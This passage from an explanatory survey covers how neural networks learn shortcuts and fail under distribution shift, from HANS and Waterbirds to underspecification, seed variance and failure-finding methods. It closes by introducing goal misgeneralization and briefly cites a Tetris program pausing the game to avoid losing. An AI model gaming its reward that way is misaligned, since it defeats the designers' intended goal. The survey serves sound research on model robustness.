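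Geirhos and colleagues trained a network with three fully connected layers that classified every training picture correctly. When they then placed the shapes anywhere in the picture, accuracy fell to 51.0%, about chance, because the network had learned to classify the shapes by location. The possible rules form nested sets: all rules, the rules that fit the training pictures, the rules that also pass an in-distribution test, and the intended rule.

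| Example of a rule | Training pictures | New pictures, same layout | Shapes anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Star" if any pixel is white | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Memorize the 4,000 pictures and guess on others | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Go by location | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Go by shape | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Ordinary testing eliminates the first two rules and cannot separate the last two.

The architecture matters here because a fully connected network has separate weights for every pixel, so it would have to learn the shape of a star again at each position. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, and the one in this experiment then averaged the results over the whole picture, which discards location. It scored 100% on both kinds of test, but that doesn't prove it had learned shape. The stars were still bigger than the moons, so counting white pixels would also have worked.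 Only a test with varied sizes could distinguish between these explanations.

Animals also find unintended solutions. Geirhos and colleagues recount how rats smelled the paint in a maze when they seemed to be navigating by subtle differences in color, which they see poorly. The ability disappeared when the experimenters controlled for smell. This story rests on a researcher's recollection. The psychologist Lloyd Morgan warned in 1903 against crediting an animal with a higher mental process when a lower one explains its behavior, and Geirhos and colleagues recommend the same caution with networks. If a network can earn a high score on an object recognition benchmark by counting patches of texture, the score is poor evidence that it recognizes objects.

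They mention a second parallel, the blocking effect. An animal that has learned to expect food after a flash of light sometimes fails to learn another signal that predicts food equally well. Something similar can happen in a network. Once one cue has made the loss small, the gradient is also small and does little to push the weights towards a second cue.

### Three shortcuts in reading

Language models had shown the same kind of failure a year earlier. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models trained on MNLI, a standard dataset for this task, were relying on three rules of thumb:

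- **Lexical overlap:** a sentence implies any other sentence built from its words.
- **Subsequence:** a sentence implies any unbroken run of its words.
- **Constituent:** a sentence implies any complete phrase or clause inside it.

They suspected that models learned these rules because examples that fit the rules far outnumber examples that contradict them in the MNLI training data. So they wrote a test set, HANS, in which each rule gives the right answer half the time, and tested four models on it. The best known was BERT, then a leading language model, which scored 84% on MNLI's own test set.

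| Rule | Where the rule goes wrong | MNLI examples for and against | BERT where the rule is right | BERT where the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 and 261 | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | "The doctor near the actor danced" does not imply "The actor danced" | 1,274 and 72 | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not imply "The artist slept" | 1,004 and 58 | 98% | 16% |

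Guessing would give 50% in the last column. The sentences are somewhat hard for people too. Paid online workers got 76% right, and three trained linguists averaged 97%. But the workers did about equally well whether the rules gave the right answer or the wrong one (75% and 77%), so following the rules probably didn't cause their mistakes.

Other tests had found that BERT could match verbs to their subjects, so it had the necessary grammatical information. Yet it scored 0% on pairs that exchange subject and object, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". McCoy and colleagues concluded that the training data had done too little to make BERT use this information. When they added 30,000 examples like those in HANS to the training data, BERT's scores rose to about 100% on all six parts of the test.

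The repair was less complete than those scores suggest. BERT had originally scored 100% on pairs like "The authors were supported by the tourists" and "The tourists supported the authors", where the second sentence follows from the first. When the researchers left this type out of the added examples but kept passive sentences where the second sentence does not follow, BERT's score on the omitted type fell to 0%. It had apparently replaced one shortcut with another, answering that the second sentence does not follow whenever the first is passive.

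These results are old, and BERT is much smaller than current language models. HANS scores can also vary with the random seed used in training. A high score from a current model would be weak evidence that it avoids shortcuts, because the HANS sentences have been public since 2019 and may be in its pretraining text.

### Simple cues and available cues

One reason for a network to learn the shortcut in MNLI is that it was nearly always right. But when several cues predict the answer equally well, simplicity bias, the tendency to learn easy patterns, can determine which one a network learns. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) showed how strong this bias can be.

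The researchers measured a cue's simplicity by the number of straight cuts needed to separate the two classes with it. With a simple cue, one class has high values and the other has low values, so one cut is enough. With a complex cue, the classes alternate along the scale in, say, five bands, which takes four cuts. Each example had one simple cue and 49 complex ones, and any one of them was enough to classify it correctly. To see which cues a trained network used, the researchers shuffled a cue's values among the examples. Shuffling the simple cue reduced the network's accuracy to chance, but shuffling all 49 complex cues did not change its predictions.

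Pictures gave the same result. The researchers stacked a handwritten 0 on a photograph of a car and a handwritten 1 on a photograph of a truck. Four standard networks used only the digit, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy from the photographs alone.

The bias can lower accuracy even when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. In another experiment, the simple cue was right only 95% of the time, while the complex cues, now with seven bands, were still always right. Networks trained without the simple cue learned the complex ones and scored 100% on new examples, but networks trained with it scored about 95%. The latter classified more than 98% of their training examples correctly, so they seem to have memorized most of the examples that the simple cue could not classify, even though the complex cues would have worked for all of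 them. Neither averaging several networks nor adversarial training fixed this.

Shah and colleagues could count cuts because they had built the data themselves. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that researchers demonstrated the bias on partly artificial datasets because they had no general, rigorous definition of a "feature". The paper supplies one for networks with one hidden layer. Simplicity bias can also cause harm in cases nobody would call a shortcut. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that a network can do worse on one group of examples than another just because that group is more complex for the network, even when the training data are balanced.

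Whether a cue is easy depends on the network as well as the cue. To measure ease before training, Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, passed pictures through a network with random weights and trained only a simple readout to recover the object's color, shape or texture. Color was easiest to recover, then shape, then texture. They then trained networks on pictures in which two of these properties always indicated the same label. The networks favored color over shape and shape over texture, the same order as before training. The preference for shape over texture is the opposite of the texture bias found in ImageNet classifiers, which is further evidence that texture bias depends partly on the training pictures.

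In a further experiment without pictures, an easy cue was right 80% of the time and a hard one 90%. The network relied on the easy one. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separated the two properties at work here. Predictivity is how often a cue gives the right answer, and availability is how easily a network can extract it. They controlled availability by multiplying each cue by a scale $a$ before adding it to the input. In an approximate theory of very wide networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units (a common type, which outputs zero for negative inputs), the network is more sensitive to whichever cue has the larger value of

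$$a\,\mu$$

where $\mu$ grows with predictivity. It is 1.28 for a cue that is right 90% of the time and 1.04 for one that is right 85% of the time. So the worse cue wins once its scale is more than about 1.24 times the other's. The theory gives the direction of the bias but not its size.

Purely linear networks were relatively unbiased in these experiments. The small linear network described earlier learned grass because the grass cue had the larger scale and the two cues always agreed in training, so no picture corrected the first steps. In these experiments the cues sometimes disagreed, and a linear model that trains for long enough can then adjust its weights to cancel the difference in scale. ReLU networks stayed biased, and deeper ones were more biased.

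Availability may also explain why backgrounds, which fill much of a photograph, have so much influence. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colors each partly predicted the class, and made the circle larger. A ResNet-18 relied too heavily on the circle even when the square predicted the class better.

### When the real cue is enough

Real cows raise a harder problem. The animal determines the label completely, and some training cows do stand on sand, so the background is the worse cue. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, asked why a network would still use it. They ruled out the easy explanations by studying only tasks that meet five conditions:

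1. The real cue always determines the right answer.
2. The real cue has the same distribution in training and at test.
3. Among pictures with the same label, the background is unrelated to the details of the animal.
4. The background takes only two values in training.
5. The two cues reach the classifier as separate inputs.

Take a linear classifier with the score $w_a x_a + w_b x_b$, where a positive score means "cow". The animal cue $x_a$ is 1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and the background cue $x_b$ is 1 for grass and −1 for sand. For data that a linear classifier can separate, gradient descent with the usual losses moves towards the maximum-margin solution. This is the one with the smallest weights that still give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side, and its boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest examples. Camels mirror cows, so there are two requirements:

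$$w_a + w_b \ge 1 \ \text{(cow on grass)}, \qquad w_a - w_b \ge 1 \ \text{(cow on sand)}$$

The smallest weights that satisfy both are $w_a = 1$ and $w_b = 0$, so the classifier ignores the background even if 99% of the cows stand on grass. This is puzzling because real networks do use the background in such situations.

**Geometric skew** is one answer. Real animals are not all equally clear. Suppose some cows are hard to make out and have $x_a = 0.2$. With many cows on grass and few on sand, the training set may well contain hard cows on grass but none on sand. The requirements become

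$$0.2\,w_a + w_b \ge 1 \ \text{(hard cow on grass)}, \qquad w_a - w_b \ge 1 \ \text{(clear cow on sand)}$$

A classifier that used only the animal would now need $w_a = 5$. If it also uses the background, $w_a = 5/3$ and $w_b = 2/3$ are enough, and because these weights are smaller, they are the maximum-margin solution. A hard cow on sand then scores $0.2 \times 5/3 - 2/3 = -1/3$, so the classifier labels it a camel, even though a classifier using only the animal would have labeled every picture correctly.

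The general argument has the same form. Let $r$ be the size of the weights needed to classify the minority (cows on sand, camels on grass) by the animal alone, divided by the size needed for the whole training set. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the background weight satisfies

$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_b \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1$$

If the minority is as hard to classify as the whole set, $r$ is 1 and the background weight cannot be positive. As the minority shrinks, $r$ falls towards 0 and the background weight must be close to 1 or more. In the example, $r$ is 0.2 and the weight of 2/3 lies between these bounds. The argument holds only if larger datasets require larger weights. The researchers observed this on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, and suspect it happens because larger datasets contain more hard examples.

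**Statistical skew** arises because training stops before gradient descent reaches the maximum-margin solution. Go back to the case where every animal is equally clear and let $p$ be the share of animals on their usual background. At the start every example pulls on the weights equally, so the background weight grows at a rate of $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$. With an exponential loss and weights that start at zero, one can solve for the weights after any training time $t$ (the learning rate times the number of steps):

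$$w_a = \tfrac12 \ln\big[(1+2pt)(1+2(1-p)t)\big], \qquad w_b = \tfrac12 \ln\frac{1+2pt}{1+2(1-p)t}$$

With 90% of the animals on their usual background:

| Training time $t$ | Animal weight | Background weight | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.12 | 1.08 | 0.26 |
| 10,000 | 8.70 | 1.10 | 0.13 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.30 | 1.10 | 0.08 |

The background weight never shrinks. The animal weight outgrows it, but only as fast as the logarithm of $t$, because the gradients shrink as the loss falls. At a learning rate of 0.001, reaching the first row takes 100,000 steps and reaching the last takes a billion. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the ratio falls in proportion to $1/\ln t$ in all their easy tasks without geometric skew, and in effect more slowly when $p$ is larger. At a ratio of 0.26, the classifier still gets a cow on ordinary sand right, but it would get the cow wrong if the background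 cue were four times as strong as in training.

To test this in real networks, the researchers needed statistical skew without geometric skew. They made two versions of every picture, one for each value of an artificial background cue, then duplicated the majority versions until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates add no new points, so the maximum-margin solution stays the same. Yet networks trained on the skewed set were more vulnerable to changes in the cue than networks trained on the balanced set, on both digits and CIFAR-10.

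The theorems cover only linear classifiers, and Nagarajan and colleagues expect deep networks to fail in further ways. Their main conclusion is that failure has no single mechanism, even in the simplest tasks. This qualifies the proposal that many failures are the same problem, because failures with the same form may still need different remedies. For instance, copying the minority pictures until the groups are equal in size removes the statistical skew but does not change the geometric skew.

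### Waterbirds

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced the standard test of remedies for shortcuts, in which a network must tell waterbirds from landbirds in images made by combining photographs of birds with separate photographs of scenery. Most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. After ordinary training, a ResNet-50 averaged 97.3% accuracy on the test images but only 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

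Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, in which 56 pictures count for very little. Sagawa and colleagues instead minimized the loss of whichever group $g$ was doing worst:

$$\min_W \; \max_g \; \hat R_g(W)$$

In practice the procedure gives each group a weight, and raises the weight of groups with a high loss as training goes on. By itself this helped only partly on Waterbirds, and not at all on a dataset of celebrity faces. Once a large network has memorized the 56 pictures along with the rest, the loss is close to zero in every group, so the procedure has no high-loss group to improve. The method therefore needs strong regularization to keep the network from fitting every training example. Sagawa and colleagues used a penalty on large network weights 10,000 times the usual strength.

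| Training on Waterbirds | Average accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Worst-group | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Ordinary, strong penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Worst-group, strong penalty | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Worst-group, strong penalty, extra allowance for small groups | 93.7% | 90.5% |

The third row shows the effect of the penalty without the new objective. A network that cannot fit all the training data fails on the rare group, because errors there add the least to the average loss.

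Besides lowering average accuracy by a few points, the remedy requires someone to know that the background is the problem and label it in every training picture. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) presented a method that needs fewer labels. Engineers train the network in the ordinary way, then freeze everything except the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into an answer. They refit that layer on a small held-out set with equal numbers from each group. As *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) describes, this set is usually half of the validation data, so the training pictures need no background labels.

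In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023), retraining the last layer raised accuracy on waterbirds on land from 72.86% to 92.55%. The network must therefore have already represented the birds well, but its original last layer gave the background too much weight. In contrast, the predictions of Shah and colleagues' networks did not depend on the complex cues at all. Pretraining partly explains why retraining the last layer works. A network trained only on ImageNet, with a new last layer for Waterbirds, reached 88.7% in the worst group, but on the celebrity faces the method reached 85% without pretraining.

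The 2023 paper also questions whether retraining the last layer removes every unwanted cue. The frozen layers still contain the background features, and a good worst-group score covers only the groups that someone thought to define. On photographs of skin lesions, some of which show a patch, the method raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64.38% to 85.84%, but accuracy on benign lesions without a patch dropped significantly.

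### Explanations after the event

A shortcut is by definition a rule that fails outside the standard test, so explaining a failure by a shortcut is nearly circular. Geirhos and colleagues' claim that networks "always learn the easiest possible solution" has a similar weakness, because without a separate measure of ease, whatever a network learned will count as the easiest solution. AISI's complaint about "post-hoc stories" is partly aimed at this kind of explanation.

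The objection is sound against many individual cases but weaker against the controlled experiments. McCoy and colleagues named their three rules before testing a model, and derived them partly from counts in the training data. Their prediction could have failed, and it did fail for human readers. Hermann and Lampinen measured which cue was easiest to recover before training began, and that order matched the trained networks' preferences. Hermann and colleagues set the availability of the cues themselves. The background weight in Nagarajan and colleagues' theorem depends on a ratio that can be computed from the training data alone.

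These predictions are still coarse. The three rules did not predict that BERT would get 39% on one type of lexical-overlap sentence and 0% on another. More seriously, each method requires someone to think of a cue, such as color, word overlap or background, before measuring how available it is, and nobody has a complete list of cues for a large set of photographs or web pages.

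## Equal test scores with different behaviour, 2019 to 2026

Two networks with the same design can learn different things from the same data. A number called the random seed determines the starting weights and the order of the training examples. If engineers train the same design on the same dataset with 100 different seeds, the 100 resulting models may have nearly the same test score but behave differently on other inputs.

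### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, identify this underspecification as a key reason why models behave unexpectedly badly in real use. The problem is not peculiar to neural networks, and a standard model of an epidemic illustrates it. Let $\beta$ be the number of people each patient infects per day at the start, and $D$ the number of days a patient stays infectious. While almost everyone is still healthy, the number of cases grows as

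$$I(t) \approx I_0\,e^{(\beta - 1/D)\,t}$$

so early case counts reveal only the difference $\beta - 1/D$. This is 0.1 if $\beta = 0.3$ and $D = 5$, and also if $\beta = 0.15$ and $D = 20$. Both settings fit the early weeks equally well, including any days held out as a test. But at the peak of the epidemic, about 6% of the population is infectious under one setting and 30% under the other.

D'Amour and colleagues also found that large networks with nearly equal test scores can behave differently. They trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on ordinary test pictures averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. They then ran stress tests, each of which checks one requirement, such as coping with degraded pictures. On heavily pixelated pictures, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points.

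Another of their case studies compared networks that detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina and that differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning. It measured calibration, which is how closely a network's predicted probabilities match the actual frequency of disease. Two of the networks were almost equally well calibrated on the four types of camera in the training data, but their calibration clearly differed on a fifth type that was absent from training. A clinic using that fifth type would get different risk estimates depending on the arbitrary choice of seed.

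D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a structural mismatch between the training data and the conditions of use. The hospital cue in the X-rays is an example of a mismatch, because any network that used it did better on the training data. A mismatch should make networks trained from most seeds fail in a similar way. With underspecification, some of the trained networks may already behave well, but their test scores don't distinguish them from the others.

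### One hundred BERTs

Both kinds of failure appear in an experiment on HANS, the test set of sentence pairs on which three rules of thumb often give the wrong answer. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT on MNLI 100 times. Only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final classifier differed between runs.

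| Test | Lowest of 100 models | Highest of 100 models |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, in-distribution | 83.6% | 84.8% |
| HANS pairs where the lexical overlap rule is wrong | 5% | 55% |
| Of these, pairs that exchange subject and object | 0% | 66% |

On MNLI, pairs of models agreed on 93.1% of the examples on average. On HANS, the models also scored fairly consistently in five of the six main categories, so the failures on the subsequence and constituent rules recurred across seeds, as expected from a mismatch. Scores varied widely only on the lexical overlap pairs in the table, so the 16% that BERT scored on them in the original HANS study was one result from a wide range.

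McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can end at many different sets of weights that fit the data equally well, and that reducing the variation may require models with stronger inductive biases. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) supports the first suggestion. It reports that grouping the 100 models by their scores on the overlap pairs gives essentially the same two groups as grouping them by where their weights lie. Moving between the weights of two models in the same group doesn't raise the loss much, but moving between the groups does.

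Some of the spread between seeds is chance, caused by which examples are in the test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) measured this by fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognize paraphrases. The smaller model's test scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the estimated standard deviation of its true accuracy was only 0.21. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08. The 15% of the smaller model's seeds that did best on a validation set scored only 0.09 points above average on the test set. The choice of examples cannot explain the HANS results, because with 1,000 pairs of each type it would typically move a score by less than two points.

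### Abilities that come and go with the seed

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. The models wrote their answers backwards and had hints for matching up the digits, as in earlier work on longer sums. At many model sizes, the scores formed two clusters, separating models that could do the longer sums from those that mostly could not. Single-layer models all failed on the longer sums, despite perfect accuracy on the lengths they were trained on.

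The clusters may explain some cases of "emergence", in which an ability appears suddenly as models get larger. Suppose failed runs score 0% and successful runs score 80%, and a larger model raises the chance of success from 40% to 60%. The average score rises from 32% to 48%, but the most common score jumps from 0% to 80%. Researchers who train one model of each size may see a sudden jump when only the chance of success has changed. Skeptics had attributed such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, but Zhao and colleagues still found two clusters when they measured the loss, which changes continuously.

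Pretraining a large language model 80 times is too expensive, so the experiment used Qwen2.5 models with the last attention layer and the output layer reset to random weights. Training then continued on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard benchmark. With 5% MMLU data, most of the 80 models with 0.5 billion weights scored near 0%. With 10%, one cluster of these models stayed near 0% and another reached at least 25%, the score for guessing. Models with 1.5 billion weights had no cluster near 0% at 10% MMLU data. A score far below guessing means that a model did not give valid answers at all, so the experiment mainly shows that the seed can determine whether a model learns the answer format. It is weaker evidence about knowledge or reasoning.

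*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) used complete pretraining runs of five Pythia models with 14 to 410 million weights, with ten seeds for each model. Abilities appeared abruptly and at random during training, when a model learned the attention patterns a task required.

### Real shifts and fair tuning

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collected datasets in which the shift between training and test data comes from an actual application, unlike artificial tests such as pixelated pictures or sentences about doctors and lawyers. One dataset tests models on tissue samples from a hospital absent from training, another on animal pictures from new camera traps, and a third on satellite images from later years. On every dataset, models trained the standard way did substantially worse out of distribution than in distribution, and existing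 remedies did not close the gap.

By then, researchers had proposed many such remedies for domain generalization. In this problem, a model trains on data from several sources, called domains, and must handle an unseen one. Most of the remedies look for something that stays constant across the training domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspected that inconsistent tuning made published comparisons unfair. For *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), they built DomainBed, a testbed with seven datasets and nine methods, including ordinary training. They tried 20 random choices of settings for each method and test domain, and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks.

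Choosing among the 20 settings is a problem because the test domain is supposed to be unseen. They compared three ways to choose: testing on validation pictures from the training domains, holding out each training domain in turn and testing on it, and testing on pictures from the test domain itself, which would be cheating in practice.

| Average accuracy on unseen domains | Training domains | Left-out domain | Test domain |
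|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |
| Worst-group training | 65.5% | 61.8% | 68.4% |
| Best of the nine methods | 67.2% | 64.7% | 69.4% |

No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average, but invariant risk minimization, the method of Arjovsky and colleagues, did much better on handwritten digits whose color is linked to the label differently in each domain. It scored 70.2% with settings chosen on the test domain, against 58.5% for ordinary training. With settings chosen on the training domains, both scored about 52%. The method could find a better solution, but the available validation data was not enough to identify the settings that produced it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings.

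*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), which introduced DomainBed, attributes the strong results of ordinary training to a larger network, careful tuning and randomly altered training pictures, and says that competing methods might also improve with these techniques. It also asks why a network trained on photographs should be able to classify cartoons. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) criticizes DomainBed for not ruling out pretrained weights, which may carry information about a supposedly unseen domain.

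Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, wanted to know where the error on unseen domains comes from. They treat a network as two parts, a feature extractor that turns a picture into a list of numbers and a classifier that turns those numbers into an answer. Then they measure four error rates:

1. The trained network's error on the training domains. If it is high, the network has underfitted.
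2. The error on the test domains after fitting the best possible new classifier to them, with the features unchanged. If it is high, the features do not separate the classes there.
3. The error on the test domains of one classifier fitted to training and test domains together. If only this is high, the features are useful in each domain but not consistent between them.
4. The trained network's actual error on the test domains.

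Suppose the four rates are 2%, 5%, 12% and 30%. The features then contain most of the information the network needs, and the largest increase, 18 points, comes from the classifier that training happened to produce. The source of the largest increase varied with the method, the dataset and the length of training. On the colored digits, most methods made the features similar across the training domains but not on the unseen one. On the tissue samples, making the features more similar across all the hospitals made them less useful at the unseen one. The decomposition requires labeled data from the test domain, so it can diagnose a failure but not predict one.

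### When one score predicts the other

Test scores are often a good guide to accuracy on other data, which is surprising given how differently models with equal scores can behave. Models kept their ranking on the rebuilt ImageNet test set, and Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested how far that pattern extends. They plotted accuracy out of distribution against accuracy in distribution for more than 3,000 models, from modern networks to old methods such as nearest neighbors. They rescaled both axes with the function $\Phi^{-1}$, which converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. The points then lay close to a straight line on many datasets, with $R^2$ of 0.996 for the rebuilt ImageNet set and 0.984 for the satellite images. Changing the training set size, training length or settings moved a model along the line but not off it.

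A simple case shows how such a line can arise. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$ and the input be $y\mu$ plus random noise of size $\sigma$, where $\mu$ is a list of $d$ numbers. A linear classifier has a direction $\theta$ of length 1 and answers with the sign of $\theta\cdot x$. Its accuracy is $\Phi(\theta\cdot\mu/\sigma)$. Now let a shift multiply $\mu$ by $\alpha$ and the noise by $\gamma$, and also move the mean by $\kappa$ in a random direction $\Delta$. Then

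$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_Q) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_P) + \frac{\kappa}{\gamma\sigma}\,\theta\cdot\Delta$$

In high dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given $\theta$, so the last term is close to zero and every classifier lies on the same line. With $\alpha/\gamma = 0.7$, an accuracy of 90% falls to 81.5%, and 99% falls to 94.8%.

The argument fails if $\Delta$ is related to what the models have learned. If some classifiers rely on the background and the shift reverses it, the last term is large for those classifiers and small for the others. HANS is a shift of this kind, so it makes sense that models with equal MNLI scores could score very differently on HANS. The line and underspecification are compatible because they concern different shifts.

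Real shifts can also break the linear relationship between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on the shifted data. On the WILDS tissue samples, models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals scored from about 50% (chance) to 95% at the new one. Adding plain random noise to CIFAR-10 pictures gave an $R^2$ of 0.44, which rose to 0.93 when Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same statistical structure as the pictures. On the camera-trap pictures, pretrained models followed a different line from models trained from scratch, which fit their own line only loosely.

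Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found real datasets on which models with higher test scores did worse out of distribution. On such datasets, picking models by test score, as DomainBed's first way of choosing settings does, will miss the models that do best out of distribution. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that wrong labels combined with irrelevant features can be enough to cause this inverse relation.

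*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) proposes predicting accuracy under shift without labels, from how often two models agree. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested such methods and found that they fail on datasets where a misleading cue, or shortcut, is strongly linked to the label, which is where people most need these predictions. The methods worked when it tested them within single categories, where no such link exists.

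### Finding failures without guessing them

Every stress test above began with someone's idea of what might go wrong. Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, start from the model's mistakes instead:

1. Run the model on labeled validation pictures and record which it gets right.
2. Use CLIP to convert each picture into an embedding, a list of numbers in a space where pictures and captions with similar content lie close together.
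3. For each class, fit a linear classifier that separates the embeddings of the mistakes from those of the successes. The direction at right angles to its boundary runs from easy pictures to hard ones.
4. Check on held-out pictures how well this classifier predicts mistakes. A high score means that the mistakes have something in common.
5. Take a general caption, such as "a photo of a person", and many more specific ones, such as "a photo of a person with a moustache". Subtract the general caption's embedding from each specific one, and pick the captions whose remainder points most strongly towards the hard end.

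The researchers use CLIP because the model's own features may be misleading. A network that has memorized its few training pictures of old women may represent them quite differently from new ones.

They tested the method by planting failures and checking whether it found them. They trained a network to tell old faces from young ones on data where most old faces were men and most young ones were women. Old women and young men made up 33% of the pictures the method searched but 89% of those it flagged. In another test, they removed most pictures of one subtype from each of 20 classes, such as beavers from aquatic mammals. The method ranked the caption for that subtype first in 80% of the classes and in the top two in 95%. On unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, it identified white cats on grass and black dogs as hard to classify, but these groups had no labels, so this result could not be checked as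 directly.

The method fits one direction per class, so it can merge two unrelated problems, and it can only choose captions from its list. In *PRIME*, Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2023) raise the more basic objection that distance in CLIP's space is a poor measure of shared content. In a dataset of faces with 40 labeled attributes, two pictures that shared at least five attributes were farther apart than a random pair 34% of the time.

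PRIME therefore starts by using a separate model to tag each picture with words such as "grass", "black" or "hanging". It discards rare tags and, within each class, tries every set of up to about four tags. It reports a set as a failure if enough pictures have all the tags (e.g. 30), accuracy on those pictures is far below the class average (e.g. by 30 points), and every tag is necessary. In a set of three, a tag counts as necessary if removing it raises accuracy on the matching pictures by at least five points. On a dataset of 88,400 animal pictures in 17 classes, the search found 132 failures in under five minutes.

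With 100 tags there are about 4 million sets of up to four, so some could look bad by chance. The important check is therefore on new pictures:

| New pictures of apes tagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| "black" | 73.21% |
| "hang" and "branch" | 56.33% |
| "hang" and "black" | 56.25% |
| "branch" and "black" | 54.67% |
| "hang", "branch" and "black" | 41.18% |

Rezaei and colleagues also had an image generator draw bears, parrots and foxes from descriptions of hard and easy groups, and the classifier did worse on the images from the hard groups. PRIME depends on its tagger, which may be weak on specialized material such as medical images. It can also be unclear what a tag refers to, since a fox picture tagged "white" may contain a white fox or a white wall. The tags show which kinds of pictures a model fails on, but not which part of the picture causes the failure.

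Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, presents a more recent method for finding the training examples that go against a shortcut. The paper argues that a fully trained network classifies most examples by the shortcut and fits the exceptions one by one, which makes its answers on the exceptions fragile. Applying the same small change to every input flips the answers on these exceptions far more often than on other examples. Giving the flagged examples more influence in training raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the true groups were known. The method needs no group labels, but it doesn't identify the shortcut.

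### Whether stress tests can be complete

These methods can only search pictures that someone has collected. If no validation picture shows a cow on sand, neither a direction nor a set of tags can reveal that cows on sand are a problem. Kumar's method has nothing to flag if every training cow stands on grass.

Twenty yes-or-no conditions, such as snow, darkness or an unfamiliar camera, have about a million combinations, which is too many to collect pictures of each. The task becomes manageable if failures depend on only a few conditions at a time. There are 9,120 ways to set three of the 20 conditions, and a single picture covers 1,140 of them. The ape results suggest that testing pairs would not be enough, since accuracy was much lower with all three tags than with any two.

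Such a test would cover only the conditions on the list, and few people would have listed the metal token in the X-rays. D'Amour and colleagues call good coverage of possible failures "a major challenge", as quoted in Discover Magazine's *Google Reveals Major Hidden Weakness In Machine Learning*. According to Datanami (2020), they advise deriving the tests from the requirements of each application instead of relying on standard benchmarks. A medical risk score, for example, might need to work in later years and for other groups of patients.

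Comparing models trained with different random seeds can help find problems in conditions that nobody thought to test, because it doesn't require knowing the right answers. If models with equal test scores disagree about an input, the training data did not determine the answer. But the models can also agree on a wrong answer. All 100 BERTs misclassified the same 526 MNLI examples, although some of those examples arguably have wrong labels.

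## Unintended goals and traits, 2021 to 2026

Most of the failures so far are wrong answers to single inputs. An agent, meaning a program that acts in an environment such as a video game, makes a long series of choices, and it can make all of them skillfully and still produce a result its designers did not want. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) contains the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its capabilities in a new environment but uses them for something other than the intended goal. An agent that gets stuck or moves at random has a different problem, because its capabilities did not carry over.

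Goal misgeneralization also differs from a badly chosen reward. The Tetris program that paused the game to avoid losing did what its reward favored. In goal misgeneralization, the reward is correct, but another goal earns just as much reward during training. Similarly, the rule about grass worked on the training photographs of cows.

### The coin at the end of the level

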